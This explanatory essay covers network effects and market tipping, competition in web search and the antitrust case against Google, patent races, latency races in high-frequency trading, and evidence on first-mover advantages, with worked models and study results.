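Telephone users gain directly from one another, because each new subscriber is one more person to call. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, distinguished this direct network effect from an indirect one, in which having more users attracts something else that users want. The owner of a games console may not care about other owners but still benefits from them, because studios write more games for a console that many people own.

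Buyers of such products have to guess which network will become large, so a product may win because people expect it to win. A firm with a large network also has less reason than a small one to make its product compatible with its rivals'. If telephone customers can call people on any network, the company with the most subscribers loses its advantage.

Search engine users don't communicate with one another, but each search leaves a record that the company can use to improve its results. Economists call this a data-driven network effect. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a model by Jens Prüfer and Christoph Schottmüller in which user data make innovation cheaper. A small firm with better technology hesitates to invest because the leader can imitate any improvement at a lower cost. The leader knows this,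 so it has little reason to invest either. The market tips, meaning it moves to one dominant product because each gain in share attracts more users.

### The threshold for tipping

Suppose that buyers choose between products A and B every month, that A is slightly better, and that buyers also look at last month's market shares. A's share s settles where

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−(0.05 + n(2s − 1))))

Here exp means e raised to the power in the brackets, 0.05 is A's advantage in quality, 2s − 1 is A's lead over B in market share, and n is the weight buyers put on that lead. Economists call this a logit rule. It is the difference form of the contest success function, with market share added to quality. Without a network effect (n = 0), A would sell about 5 per cent more than B.

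| Weight on market share, n | A's final share if it starts at 50% | A's final share if it starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 51% |
| 1 | 52% | 52% |
| 1.8 | 61% | 61% |
| 2.5 | 87% | 16% |
| 3 | 93% | 8% |

Up to n = 1.8, A ends up ahead whatever its initial market share. At n = 2.5, A needs about 45 per cent of the market at the outset to win. If it starts with less, B ends up with 84 per cent, although B is worse.

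The threshold lies at n = 2. Suppose that the two products are equally good and have half the market each, and that A then gains one percentage point by luck. Its lead over B widens by two points, which adds 0.02n to the sum in the exponent. The slope of the logit curve is s(1 − s), which is 1/4 when the shares are even. Next month A is therefore above half by

2n × 1/4 = n/2

percentage points. If n is below 2, this is less than the original point, and the lucky gain fades away month by month. If n is above 2, the gain grows until one product dominates.

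Below the threshold, the same feedback enlarges a real advantage. A's better quality first raises its share to 1.25 points above half. That gain attracts another n/2 times as large, which attracts a third in the same proportion, and so on. At n = 1.8 these gains would add up to ten times the original, but the actual total is nearly nine times, because the curve flattens as A's share moves away from half. A's sales are then 1.55 times B's, so the 5 per cent lead in quality has an amplification of about 9.

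A's advantage also makes it harder for B to hold the market, which B can do only if n is above about 2.23. At n = 2.5, a newcomer with almost no users still takes over if it is good enough that it would outsell the incumbent by 17 per cent if there were no network effect. At n = 3, that figure rises to 51 per cent.

### Lock-in by early chance

In 1989 the economist Brian Arthur published a model of what he called lock-in, in which early chance events permanently determine which of two products, A or B, wins. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order. Some naturally prefer A and others B, nobody can reverse a purchase, and each sale makes a product more attractive to later buyers. Once A is far enough ahead, every later buyer chooses it, including those who would otherwise prefer B.

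Suppose that lock-in happens as soon as one product is ten sales ahead. If half the buyers naturally prefer each product, this takes 100 buyers on average and either product is equally likely to win. If 55 per cent prefer A, the chance that A wins is

0.55¹⁰ / (0.55¹⁰ + 0.45¹⁰) = 88%

This is Tullock's formula with a decisiveness of 10. The more popular product gets all later sales 88% of the time and none of them the other 12%.

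Critics of this theory doubt that markets often get stuck with a worse product, because the owner of the better one can pay to overcome its early disadvantage. In the logit model at n = 2.5, A could escape its 16 per cent share with a discount worth about 0.11 to each buyer, roughly twice its advantage in quality, and could drop the discount once its share passed 45 per cent. Lock-in is therefore more likely where nobody owns the better technology or its owner cannot afford to subsidise users.

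### What keeps a market from tipping

Several conditions reduce the weight n or the importance of an early lead. One is multi-homing, when customers use several competing products at once. Customers who use both A and B add equally to both networks, so they give neither an advantage. If a fraction m of all customers do this, n falls to n(1 − m). A market with n = 2.5 no longer tips if a fifth or more of its customers use both products.

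Varied tastes have a similar effect. If buyers' personal preferences are spread twice as widely, quality and market share both count half as much in their decisions. In the example with n = 2.5, A would end up with 52 per cent of the market instead of 87.

Congestion weakens the network effect, for example when a popular service becomes slow or fills with spam. If congestion has a weight of 1 on the same scale, n falls from 2.5 to 1.5 and A ends up with 55 per cent.

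Low switching costs remove the lock-in in Arthur's model, where every purchase is final, but they don't necessarily keep a market from tipping. In the logit model, buyers choose again each month and the market still tips. Each buyer prefers the product that others use, so free switching helps only if enough people switch together.

They can do this more easily if users care mainly about reaching a small group. Facebook started in 2004 with students at one university, who wanted to reach each other and had little reason to care how many people used MySpace elsewhere. By the end of the decade, Facebook was larger than MySpace.

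### Two explanations of Google's share

Google handles about 90 per cent of the world's web searches. It says that it earned this share with better results, that users can leave with one click, and that more data brings only modest gains. The US Department of Justice, which sued the company in 2020, argued that Google had protected its position with contracts that made it the default search engine, the one people get unless they change a setting. Google pays about $26 billion a year to be the default.

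Both explanations could be true and could reinforce each other. Being the default search engine brings in searches, which produce data that improve the results, and advertising next to those results pays for the default placement. The loop's strength depends largely on how much the data improve results and how many users the better results attract.

### From clicks to better results

A search engine records which results people click. If most people who type a certain query skip the first link and choose the third, the engine can move the third link up. It can also connect queries that lead to clicks on the same pages, so that searches for restaurants in Pasadena help it answer a search for an Ethiopian restaurant there. *Scale Effects in Web Search* (He, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) grouped 1.1 billion different queries this way and found only about 118 million intentions behind them.

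The researchers also followed about 18,000 queries on two large search engines that had been rare and then became moderately popular. Over the first 1,000 clicks on a query, the click-through rate (the share of searches that led to a click) rose by about 2 percentage points from a level near 70 per cent. About 98 per cent of the clicks went to pages that the engine already knew, so better ranking, rather than new pages, explains the gain. If a newcomer could reach 60 per cent without any data, 2 points would be about a fifth of the gap between it and the large engines. Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft, whose search engine Bing is Google's main American competitor.

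Klein and colleagues ran a cleaner test with Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich. In April 2020, Cliqz answered the same queries with the same algorithm but different shares of its stored click data, from 0.1 to 100 per cent. Hired assessors then rated the results without knowing which engine had produced them. For popular queries, Cliqz needed only a fifth of the data to produce its best results, which were about as good as Google's and Bing's.

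Cliqz's results for rare queries were much worse than Google's, and they were still improving with more data when Cliqz had used all the data it had. Each of these queries occurred only about once a week among the users Cliqz could observe, but together they made up 74 per cent of the traffic. Cliqz announced soon afterwards that it was closing.

In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) estimated how much Bing would gain from more data, using its records of 43,991 search terms that had not appeared in the previous year. Each doubling of the number of searches for a term raised the click-through rate by roughly the same amount. By this estimate, access to all of Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate only from 23.5 to 24.8 per cent.

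The studies disagree less than it seems. If every doubling of searches brings the same gain, an additional million searches improves a small engine a lot and a large one very little. A lack of data probably hurts a newcomer like Cliqz much more than Bing.

### From better results to market share

Allcott and colleagues also ran a field experiment to separate the effects of quality, defaults and inattention. In spring 2024 they recruited Americans who searched on desktop or laptop computers, installed software that recorded which search engine each person used, and followed 1,461 of them for two months. At the start, 96 per cent mainly used Google. Hardly any of them used more than one search engine, although doing so is free.

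The researchers asked one group of Google users to choose a default search engine and showed them how to set it. Only 1.2 per cent chose Bing. Habit and the trouble of changing a setting therefore explain very little of Google's share among these users, who believed Google was better, whether or not it was.

The researchers offered another group money to use Bing for two weeks. A payment of $1 raised Bing's share of the group's searches to 31 per cent, $10 to 64 per cent and $25 to 74 per cent. Many people were therefore almost indifferent between the two engines, while about a quarter strongly preferred Google. When the participants chose again after the two weeks, without payment, 33 per cent of those who had switched for $10 stayed with Bing. Two-thirds of the people who stayed and answered a later survey said Bing was better than they had expected.

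A third group was offered $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and nobody reminded them to change back. Those who accepted still made 46 per cent of their searches on Bing two months later. Asked why, 42 per cent of the remaining Bing users said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort, and 38 per cent said they preferred Bing.

From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimated that 34 per cent of users never reconsider their search engine. They then simulated the American desktop market, where Google and Bing have 93 per cent of searches, under different conditions.

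| Simulated change | Google's share against Bing | Gain to users, dollars per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 0 |
| Everyone makes an active choice | 89.1% | 5.47 |
| Everyone knows how good Bing is | 79.7% | 0.32 |
| Both of these | 75.8% | 5.92 |
| Choice screen in Google's browser, Chrome | 87.6% | 0.07 |
| Bing as the default in all browsers | 50.1% | −72.93 |
| Bing as the default for two weeks, then a choice screen | 74.1% | 0.06 |
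| Google shares its click data with Bing | 88.9% | 0.01 |

Google would thus have about three-quarters of this market even if every user were attentive and well informed, which supports its claim that people prefer it. The rest of its lead comes from frictions, mainly that Google users underestimate Bing because they never try it. Defaults matter largely because they keep people from trying the alternative.

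The typical Chrome user would need to be paid only $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks, yet Google, with this small perceived advantage, has eight times Bing's market share. Because search is free, a slightly worse engine cannot compete by charging less. Bing does pay its users rewards worth up to $10 a month, and two-thirds of the Bing users in the study gave these rewards as a reason for using it.

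The experiment also tested how much users care about quality. The researchers secretly reversed the order of the links on each results page for some of the people they had paid to use Bing. These users rated Bing lower, but its share afterwards was only 3.4 percentage points smaller, with a margin of error of nearly 6 points.

More data improve Bing's results only a little, and better results attract few users, so the feedback between data and users is weak. In the simulations, this feedback enlarged changes in market share by only about 1 per cent. In the logit model, feedback of that size would correspond to a weight n of about 0.02, a hundredth of the value required for tipping.

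The estimate covers only click data, so it leaves out other advantages of size, such as spreading the cost of a web index over more searches. It also gives little information about an engine as small as Cliqz. The sample was younger and better educated than the American population, and switching may be harder on phones. Microsoft supplied the search records, three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and one had been a litigation consultant for Google.

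### The case against Google

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, mainly through its exclusive default contracts. In September 2025 he banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to give competitors some of its search data and let them show its results as part of their own services. He refused to make Google sell Chrome or stop paying for defaults. According to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), a different judge took the same approach in September 2026 in a separate case about Google's advertising technology, restricting the company's conduct instead of breaking it up.

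If Allcott and colleagues are right, sharing click data will hardly change Google's market share. Klein and colleagues expect it to do more, because it would help small engines with rare queries, but they too think it is probably not enough on its own. Syndication could help newcomers more quickly, since they would not have to build good results for rare queries themselves. They would still have to persuade people to try an unfamiliar search engine.

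Google has yet to carry out these remedies in full. At a hearing on 30 October 2026, nearly a year after his final orders, Mehta said he was worried about the delays (Koenig, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*, 2026). Two weeks later, the committee of experts overseeing the remedies told him that Google could also supply syndicated results to generative AI companies while preventing them from using the results for grounding (Koenig, *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*, 2026). Grounding means basing a model's answers on the results.

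Both sides have appealed. The government wants the appeals court to uphold the ruling but also to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Several states argue that Google could otherwise use its gains from one round of competition to win the next, because it would be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (quoted in Dreid, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, 2026).

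Google replies that the case punishes it for dominance it earned (Koenig, 2026, *Google Makes Last DC Circ. Push Against DOJ's Search Win*). The appeals court will hear both sides in January 2027, according to *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* (Perlman, 2026).

### Why the early leaders lost

When Google started in 1998, Yahoo and AltaVista had far more users, yet within a few years Google had overtaken both. Pioneers have lost their lead in other industries too, but in search the conditions for tipping were largely missing.

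The early engines ranked pages mainly by the words on them and made little use of clicks, so having more users hardly improved their results. Google ranked a page by the number and importance of the links to it. Anyone could collect those links from the public web, whereas a search engine's click records are private. Users paid nothing to switch and lost nothing if their friends stayed with another engine.

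The number of internet users was also growing fast. If a leader has 80 per cent of a market, the market becomes five times as large, and every new user chooses a rival, the leader's share falls to 16 per cent even though it loses no customers. A newcomer can therefore win in a growing market by attracting people who have no habits yet.

Yahoo also helped its rival Google by using it to supply search results from 2000 to 2004, which gave Google the searches of Yahoo's visitors to learn from as well as its own.

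He and colleagues think that a large enough improvement in the algorithm could still outweigh a bigger rival's advantage in data, but only if users notice it. Microsoft built a version of ChatGPT into Bing in February 2023, and more than a year later, 96 per cent of the people in the field experiment still mainly used Google. The Google users who accepted $10 to switch rated Google's AI chat slightly better than Bing's before they tried Bing, and slightly worse after two weeks.

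## Races decided by speed: patents and high-frequency trading

Web users could leave Yahoo for Google years after Yahoo had built its lead, but a patent goes to one firm. A rival that makes the same discovery a month later may get nothing for years of research. Unlike hurdlers, firms in a patent race have time to watch each other and decide whether to carry on. Trading firms on stock exchanges run races that last a few millionths of a second, with a new one starting about a minute later.

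### A head start of one month

Suppose a patent is worth $100 million and research costs a firm $10 million a year. A firm's chance of making the discovery rises with experience, from 2 per cent a year after one year of research to 4 per cent a year after two, and so on. A firm working alone needs 8.9 years on average, so it spends $89 million and makes a profit of $11 million. If two firms start together and both continue until one makes the discovery, that takes 6.3 years on average. Each firm then spends $63 million for an even chance of winning $100 million, and loses $13 million on average.

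If one firm started a month before the other and both stayed to the end, the follower would still win 49.5 per cent of the time. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that the follower nevertheless drops out at once.

Research becomes more promising with experience, so a firm that has done it for about a year and a half can expect to break even against an equal rival. The leader reaches that point a month before the follower, and from then on it will stay in the race whatever the follower does. The follower would then have to drop out, after spending about $15 million while its chance of discovery was never more than 3 per cent a year. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower does better not to start and the leader has no reason to give way in the early months. Economists call this ε-preemption, after the mathematical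 symbol for an arbitrarily small amount.

Preemption happens here even though luck largely decides who makes the discovery, because the follower can never get ahead in experience. It works at the same pace as the leader, so it stays a month behind for as long as the race lasts.

The prize must also be large enough for one firm but too small for two. In the example, nobody starts if the patent is worth less than $89 million. If it is worth more than about $125 million, both firms stay to the end, because each expects a profit even against a rival. A month's head start decides the race only if the patent's value is between those figures. The argument also assumes that firms don't make empty threats. If the follower could commit to staying whatever happened, the leader would leave instead.

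### How a follower stays in the race

If the leader cannot see what the follower is doing, the follower may be able to catch up before the leader reacts. Suppose two firms racing for a patent worth $10 million learn of each other's progress only at the end of each quarter. Each quarter, a firm can take one step for $1 million or two for $3 million. If both firms finish in the same quarter, the patent goes to the one that has gone further, or to either with equal chance if they are tied.

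When the leader is one step from the end and the follower is two, each firm must be unpredictable. If the leader always took the single cheap step, the follower could sprint and force a tie. If the leader always sprinted, the follower would quit, and the leader would pay for speed it did not need. By the method of Fudenberg and colleagues, the leader sprints 40 per cent of the time and the follower quits 60 per cent of the time. The follower wins 12 per cent of such races, just enough to cover its costs on average.

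In this model a follower two steps behind always quits. If the firms got their reports twice as often, the largest gap at which a follower keeps competing would halve, and as the reporting delay approaches zero, preemption returns. Better information about a rival can thus make a small lead more decisive. *Preemption Games with Private Information* finds that stronger patent rights need not lead firms to disclose more of their research.

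Chance can also put a follower ahead if research has several stages. A less experienced firm may make the first breakthrough by luck, and its rival may then be the one to give up. In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *Patent Races and Market Structure*, Vickers (1985) calculated how hard two firms would work in a three-stage race. A firm that works harder is likely to finish its current stage sooner, but doubling the effort quadruples the running cost. The table gives the efforts for a prize worth 1, which determine each firm's chance of winning.

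| Stages left for leader and follower | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Leader's chance of winning | Leader's chance if both always worked equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 and 3 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 77% | 69% |
| 1 and 3 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 94% | 88% |
| 2 and 2 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 and 2 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 80% | 75% |
| 1 and 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 50% | 50% |

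Firms work hardest when they are level and close to the end, which is also when AI developers in such a race might be most tempted to skip safety tests. Most of the leader's advantage comes from having fewer stages left, and the follower's discouragement adds five to nine percentage points to the leader's chance of winning. Expected profits differ more than the chances of winning. A leader with one stage left, facing a follower with two, can expect a profit of 62 per cent of the prize, while the follower can expect 8 per cent.

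The follower never quits in this model because a very small effort costs almost nothing, whereas in the earlier example a firm had to pay $10 million a year or leave. A small head start is therefore most likely to end a race when it is expensive just to stay in.

Grossman and Shapiro modeled a two-stage race in *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1987) and also found that the leader works harder than the follower, and that both speed up if the follower catches up. Harris and Vickers reached similar results in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987). Their earlier model, in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), left out chance, and in it the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival.

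A follower can also make a race depend more on luck by choosing a riskier method, much as a losing American football team throws a long pass in the last seconds. In the model in *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), a follower that can do this stays in the contest unless it is far behind. As the method's risk shrinks to zero, the follower loses its reason to stay, and an arbitrarily small lead is decisive again.

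### When the firm behind tries harder

These models predict that the leader does more research than the follower, but *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (Lerner, 1997) found that among makers of computer disk drives, firms that trailed the leader innovated more. The result took account of differences in technological opportunity, access to finance and the turnover of firms. It was weaker for companies that made drives for their own use, which had fewer outside customers to win. *Is AI like disk drives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the maker of the densest drive could take significant market share from its competitors, so every firm had a reason to try to build it.

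Jennifer Reinganum explained in 1983 why the leader might try less. Suppose the leader earns $100 million a year from the best existing drive, and a new generation would earn its maker $200 million. The leader would gain only $100 million, because the new drive would replace its own sales, while a newcomer would gain the full $200 million.

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery had argued a year earlier that a monopolist has more at stake than a newcomer. If a monopolist earns $100 million a year and each firm would earn $30 million after sharing the market, the monopolist would pay up to $70 million a year to keep the newcomer out, while the newcomer would pay at most $30 million a year to get in. Which argument applies depends largely on whether the monopolist expects someone else to make the discovery soon, because it would then compare winning with losing the race rather than with keeping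 its current profits.

Vickers added that how two firms compete affects which one wins the next patent. Suppose that their costs are $9 and $10 a unit and that a new patent would cut the winner's cost to $8. If customers all buy from the cheaper firm, that firm can charge just under its rival's cost. Either firm earns nothing if it loses the patent, but the leader earns $2 a unit if it wins and the follower only $1. The leader will therefore pay more for the patent and widen its lead.

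The follower can have more to gain from winning if both firms make a profit. Suppose instead that each firm chooses how much to produce and the price is $20 minus their total output. By the standard formula for such markets, winning instead of losing is worth $10.70 to the leader and $11.70 to the follower, so the follower outbids the leader and takes the lead. Fierce price competition can therefore make an industry more lopsided over time than gentler competition does.

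### Picking off stale quotes

A patent race may take a decade, and the loser may never recover its costs. Trading firms race for much smaller prizes, many thousands of times a day. Most stock exchanges keep a continuous list of standing offers to buy and sell, and their computers process messages one at a time, in the order they arrive.

Suppose that a share is worth £10.01, and that a trading firm offers to buy it at £10.00 and to sell it at £10.02. A firm that makes both offers is a market maker, and it earns a penny a share from each investor who trades with it. The price of the same share then jumps to £10.05 on another exchange. For a moment, the old offer to sell at £10.02 remains on the first exchange, where it is now out of date, or stale. The race has three steps:

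1. The market maker's computer sends a message to cancel the offer.
2. At almost the same time, other firms' computers send orders to buy at £10.02.
3. The exchange acts on the message that arrives first. If that is a buy order, its sender gains 3p a share at the market maker's expense, and all the later messages fail.

Traders call this latency arbitrage, or sniping, and it needs no secret information. It also happens with different assets whose prices move together, such as Chicago-traded futures on the S&P 500 index of American shares and funds that hold those shares.

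Being as fast as everyone else doesn't protect the market maker. If ten equally fast firms take part, one is trying to cancel the stale offer and nine are trying to buy it, so the market maker cancels in time only one time in ten. It covers these losses by widening the gap between its buying and selling prices, which makes trading more expensive for ordinary investors.

### A prize that does not shrink

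Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, explained why firms keep spending on speed even though all of them get faster. The money that they compete for in a year is

Π = λ × G

where λ is the number of price jumps that leave stale quotes behind and G is the average gain from picking them off. How fast the firms are does not enter the formula. If N equally fast firms each win an equal share and each pays c a year for its technology, new firms enter until

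Π / N = c

Multiplying both sides by N shows that the firms together spend the whole prize on speed, like bidders in an all-pay auction.

Suppose the prize is $10 million a year and the technology costs $1 million, so ten firms take part. One of them then spends another $1 million on a faster connection. It wins every race until its rivals copy it. They then all have equal chances again, but each now has costs of $2 million, so the prize supports only five firms. More expensive technology therefore leaves fewer competitors, although the survivors may be no further apart in speed than before.

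A gap between S&P 500 prices in Chicago and New York typically lasted 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 and 7 thousandths in 2011, but the profit from a typical gap hardly changed. Budish and his co-authors estimated that trading on these gaps was worth about $75 million a year.

### Seventy-one thousand races a day

Ordinary market data record only the messages that change the list of offers, so they show who won a race but not who lost. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used London Stock Exchange records that also included failed messages. The records covered the 350 largest listed companies in autumn 2015. They contained 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days, according to *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* (2021), a summary by the NBER, an American economic research organisation.

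The researchers found about 71,000 races a day, including about one a minute for a typical share among the 100 largest companies. The average gap between the winner and the first loser was 79 microseconds, or millionths of a second, but the most common gap was 5 to 10 microseconds. Light travels just 1.5 to 3 kilometres in 5 to 10 microseconds, which is why firms pay to put their computers in the same building as the exchange's.

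For the 100 largest companies, races made up about 22 per cent of trading volume. The share rises to 44 per cent if a race can include messages arriving up to 3,000 microseconds apart. An average race was worth about half a tick (the smallest step by which a price can change), or about £2. In a fifth of races, the winner was losing money a second later.

At £2 each, 71,000 races a day yield some £140,000. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that such races are worth about $5 billion a year across all the world's stock markets, but they extrapolated from nine weeks on a single exchange, so the figure is only a rough guide.

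Six firms accounted for 82 per cent of the wins in these races and 87 per cent of the losses. They took about 80 per cent of the shares that changed hands in races, but had posted only 42 per cent of the offers that the winners accepted, so on balance money flowed from other market participants to the fastest firms. The researchers estimate that races cost investors the equivalent of £53 on every £1 million traded outside them, and that ending the races would make trading 17 per cent cheaper.

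### Why one firm does not win them all

The fastest firm does not win every race, even though the first message takes everything. The top three firms won about 55 per cent of races between them but also accounted for 66 per cent of the losses, so they regularly beat one another.

Part of the explanation is random variation in computers and networks. In about 4 per cent of races, the exchange processed the winner's message first even though it arrived slightly after the loser's. The firms' own response times surely vary too. Suppose two firms' response times each vary from race to race with a standard deviation of 10 microseconds. If one firm is faster by 1 microsecond on average, it wins 53 per cent of their races. If it is faster by 10 microseconds, it wins 76 per cent, and if by 30 microseconds, 98 per cent.

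Each race has its own prize, so a firm that wins 53 per cent of them gets only about 53 per cent of the money. The firms' speed ranking may also change with the source of the news, because a firm with the best connection to Frankfurt may not have the best one to Chicago, and its software may react faster to some signals than to others.

A lasting speed advantage is profitable. In a 2019 study of the Swedish stock market, Matthew Baron and co-authors found that faster trading firms earned significantly more. Firms that moved up the speed ranking after buying a better connection inside the exchange's data centre also traded more profitably. These upgrades are better evidence than a comparison of fast and slow firms, which may differ in other ways, although firms might upgrade when they expect good business. The study covers all of the firms' trading, so it does not show how much of the extra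 profit came from trading against stale quotes.

### Changing the rules of the race

The first message wins the race only because exchanges process messages one at a time. Budish and colleagues proposed frequent batch auctions, in which exchanges collect orders and match them all at once at a single price, for example every tenth of a second.

A tenth of a second is 100,000 microseconds, so a firm that is 10 microseconds faster than its rival benefits only about once in 10,000 times, when news arrives so late in the interval that its message reaches the auction and its rival's does not. If both messages get in, the firms must compete on price. In the earlier example, one firm might bid £10.03 for the stale offer, its rival would then bid £10.04, and so on up to about £10.05. The market maker therefore sells its shares at close to their new value and has no loss to recover from investors.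 Firms that know something the others don't would still profit from it.

A speed bump is a smaller change, in which the exchange delays some or all messages. Delaying every message equally would preserve the order of arrival, so a useful speed bump must treat messages differently. IEX, an American exchange, delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds but can adjust the prices of certain standing orders without delay. Other exchanges have delayed only orders that take an existing offer, which gives market makers time to cancel.

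Results from such experiments are mixed. In 2015 TSX Alpha, a Canadian exchange, began to impose a delay of one to three milliseconds on orders that took existing offers. In a 2018 Bank of Canada working paper, Lisa Anderson and colleagues found no evidence that trading costs changed across the Canadian market. Haoming Chen and colleagues found that market makers on Alpha used the delay to withdraw offers ahead of large orders, and that costs rose on other exchanges. Alpha changed its fees at the same time, so the effect of the delay is hard to isolate. American regulators rejected a similar plan by the exchange Cboe EDGA in 2020.

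Batch auctions have a longer record, but it offers little evidence about the race for speed. The Taiwan Stock Exchange matched orders every few seconds until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading, the opposite of what Budish and his co-authors recommend. Since 2015, Cboe has run auctions in Europe that last up to a tenth of a second, but they operate beside continuous markets, where traders can still snipe stale quotes.

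Exchanges also make money from the race. Budish, Lee and Shim (2024), in *Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, argue that competition keeps trading fees low, so exchanges profit mainly by selling speed, such as fast data and space near their computers. An exchange that removed the advantage of being a few microseconds faster would lose customers for those services, even if investors were better off.

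## First movers and fast followers

The first trader to act on an outdated price quote keeps the profit whatever its rivals do next, but a company that opens a new market has to defend it for years against rivals who can study what it did. Economists call the benefit of entering a market early a first-mover advantage. The first company to enter is the pioneer, and a fast follower enters soon afterwards and learns from it.

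### What a pioneer can keep

Lieberman and Montgomery (1988), in *First-Mover Advantages*, traced the advantage of moving first to three sources: a lead in technology, control of scarce assets, and the cost to customers of switching sellers. Ten years later they added network effects.

A lead in technology can come from experience. Suppose a firm's cost per unit falls by 20 per cent each time its total output doubles. If the pioneer has made 4,000 units and a follower 1,000, the pioneer is two doublings ahead and its cost is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of the follower's. If each then makes 1,000 units a month, their totals after a year are 16,000 and 13,000, and the pioneer's cost advantage has shrunk from 36 per cent to about 6.5 per cent. It stays at 36 per cent only if the pioneer keeps producing four times as much as the follower.

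A first mover's know-how may also reach its rivals. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 2012) cites Lieberman's finding that followers were able to enter 39 chemical industries late, despite strong learning effects, because production methods had spread.

Scarce assets include raw materials, good locations and a place in customers' minds. A place in customers' minds can matter even when the products hardly differ. In Trondheim, Norway, researchers found that the pioneering discount grocery chain kept an advantage over rivals whose shops were essentially similar.

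Switching costs protect a pioneer's existing customers. If a company has spent $5,000 training its staff to use one program, a rival program must be worth at least $5,000 more to justify switching. New customers have no such cost, so this protection matters less in a fast-growing market, such as the one where Google overtook Yahoo.

### What followers gain

Lieberman and Montgomery also listed what helps late entrants. Followers can free-ride on the pioneer's spending, for example on teaching buyers what the product is for. They can wait until it is clear which technology works and what customers want. New technology can give them another way into the market, and the pioneer may be slow to adapt.

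By waiting, a follower can see where the pioneer misjudged its customers. Maxwell House's Maxim was the first freeze-dried coffee, but Nestlé's Taster's Choice found a better position in the market and overtook it, according to *Late Mover Advantage* (Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi, 1998). Lieberman and Montgomery (1998), in *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages*, warned that early entrants may also acquire the "wrong" resources, which turn out to have little value as the market develops.

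### Counting the pioneers that failed

By the 1980s, several studies had found that pioneers held about 30 per cent of their markets on average, far more than late entrants. *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) suggested that flaws in the data might explain this finding. Much of the evidence came from a database called PIMS, in which each business described itself as a pioneer, an early follower or a late entrant. Firms that had gone out of business could not take part, and 52 per cent of the participants called themselves pioneers, sometimes including several competitors in the same market.

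Golder and Tellis instead did historical research, using 450 articles and 125 books and looking for accounts written while each market was still new. A 1960s magazine, for instance, described Howard Johnson's, not McDonald's, as the "most fabulous success story in restaurant chains". They defined the pioneer as the first firm to sell in a new product category, and counted it as a failure if its brand had disappeared from that category. In each of 36 categories, from sewing machines to video recorders, they also identified the early leader, the firm with the largest market share when sales began to grow.

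| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market when studied | 11% | 53% |

The early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers, but only five years after them in markets that began after the Second World War. The firms leading at the time of the study had entered 20 years after the pioneers, or 11 years after them in the post-war markets.

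These figures suggest that the surveys overstated pioneers' market share partly because they missed the pioneers that failed. When Golder and Tellis left out the failed pioneers, the average share of the rest rose from 10 to 19 per cent, which accounts for about half of the difference from the earlier studies. Much of the remainder probably arose because the surveys counted early leaders as pioneers. The early leaders' 28 per cent is close to the share the surveys reported for pioneers, and an employee of a firm that has led its market for decades may well believe that it was also the first.

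However, the table does not show a fast follower's chances of success. A firm counts as an early leader only if it had already won the largest share, so the comparison with pioneers leaves out followers that entered at the same time and failed. The surveys left out unsuccessful pioneers in much the same way.

The result also depends on how markets are defined. Golder and Tellis treat 3M, which sold a copying machine in 1950, as the pioneer of copiers and Xerox, which entered in 1959, as a follower. Lieberman and Montgomery object that Xerox pioneered plain-paper copying. Reclassifying Xerox alone would raise the proportion of pioneers that still led from 11 to 14 per cent. Golder and Tellis reply that every market leader would count as a pioneer if categories were drawn narrowly enough.

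One critic told the Los Angeles Times (1996) that the 47 per cent failure rate was too high because many start-ups end in a profitable sale. Golder and Tellis studied market share instead of profit, and they concede that some of the failed pioneers may have made good money. A 2003 study by William Boulding and Markus Christen looked at profits and found that pioneers earned more than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and less after that. Its data came from PIMS, so the early advantage may again reflect the absence of failed firms.

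Even a real difference in profit would not prove that entering first caused it, because better firms may be more likely to go first. Franco, Sarkar and colleagues (2009) found that firms with weak technology that pioneered new product generations survived less well than firms that entered later or not at all. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* (2026), Lieberman now thinks that "on balance, first-movers don't do well", though he still recommends that small start-ups pioneer, at least in a niche.

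### How fast rivals copy, and at what cost

Followers can profit from a pioneer's work only if copying is cheaper than inventing. In 1981 the economist Edwin Mansfield and his colleagues published data on 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. According to Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, legal imitation cost on average about 65 per cent as much as developing the original product and took about 70 per cent as long. No imitator had yet appeared for 14 of the products, so these averages rest partly on the innovators' estimates.

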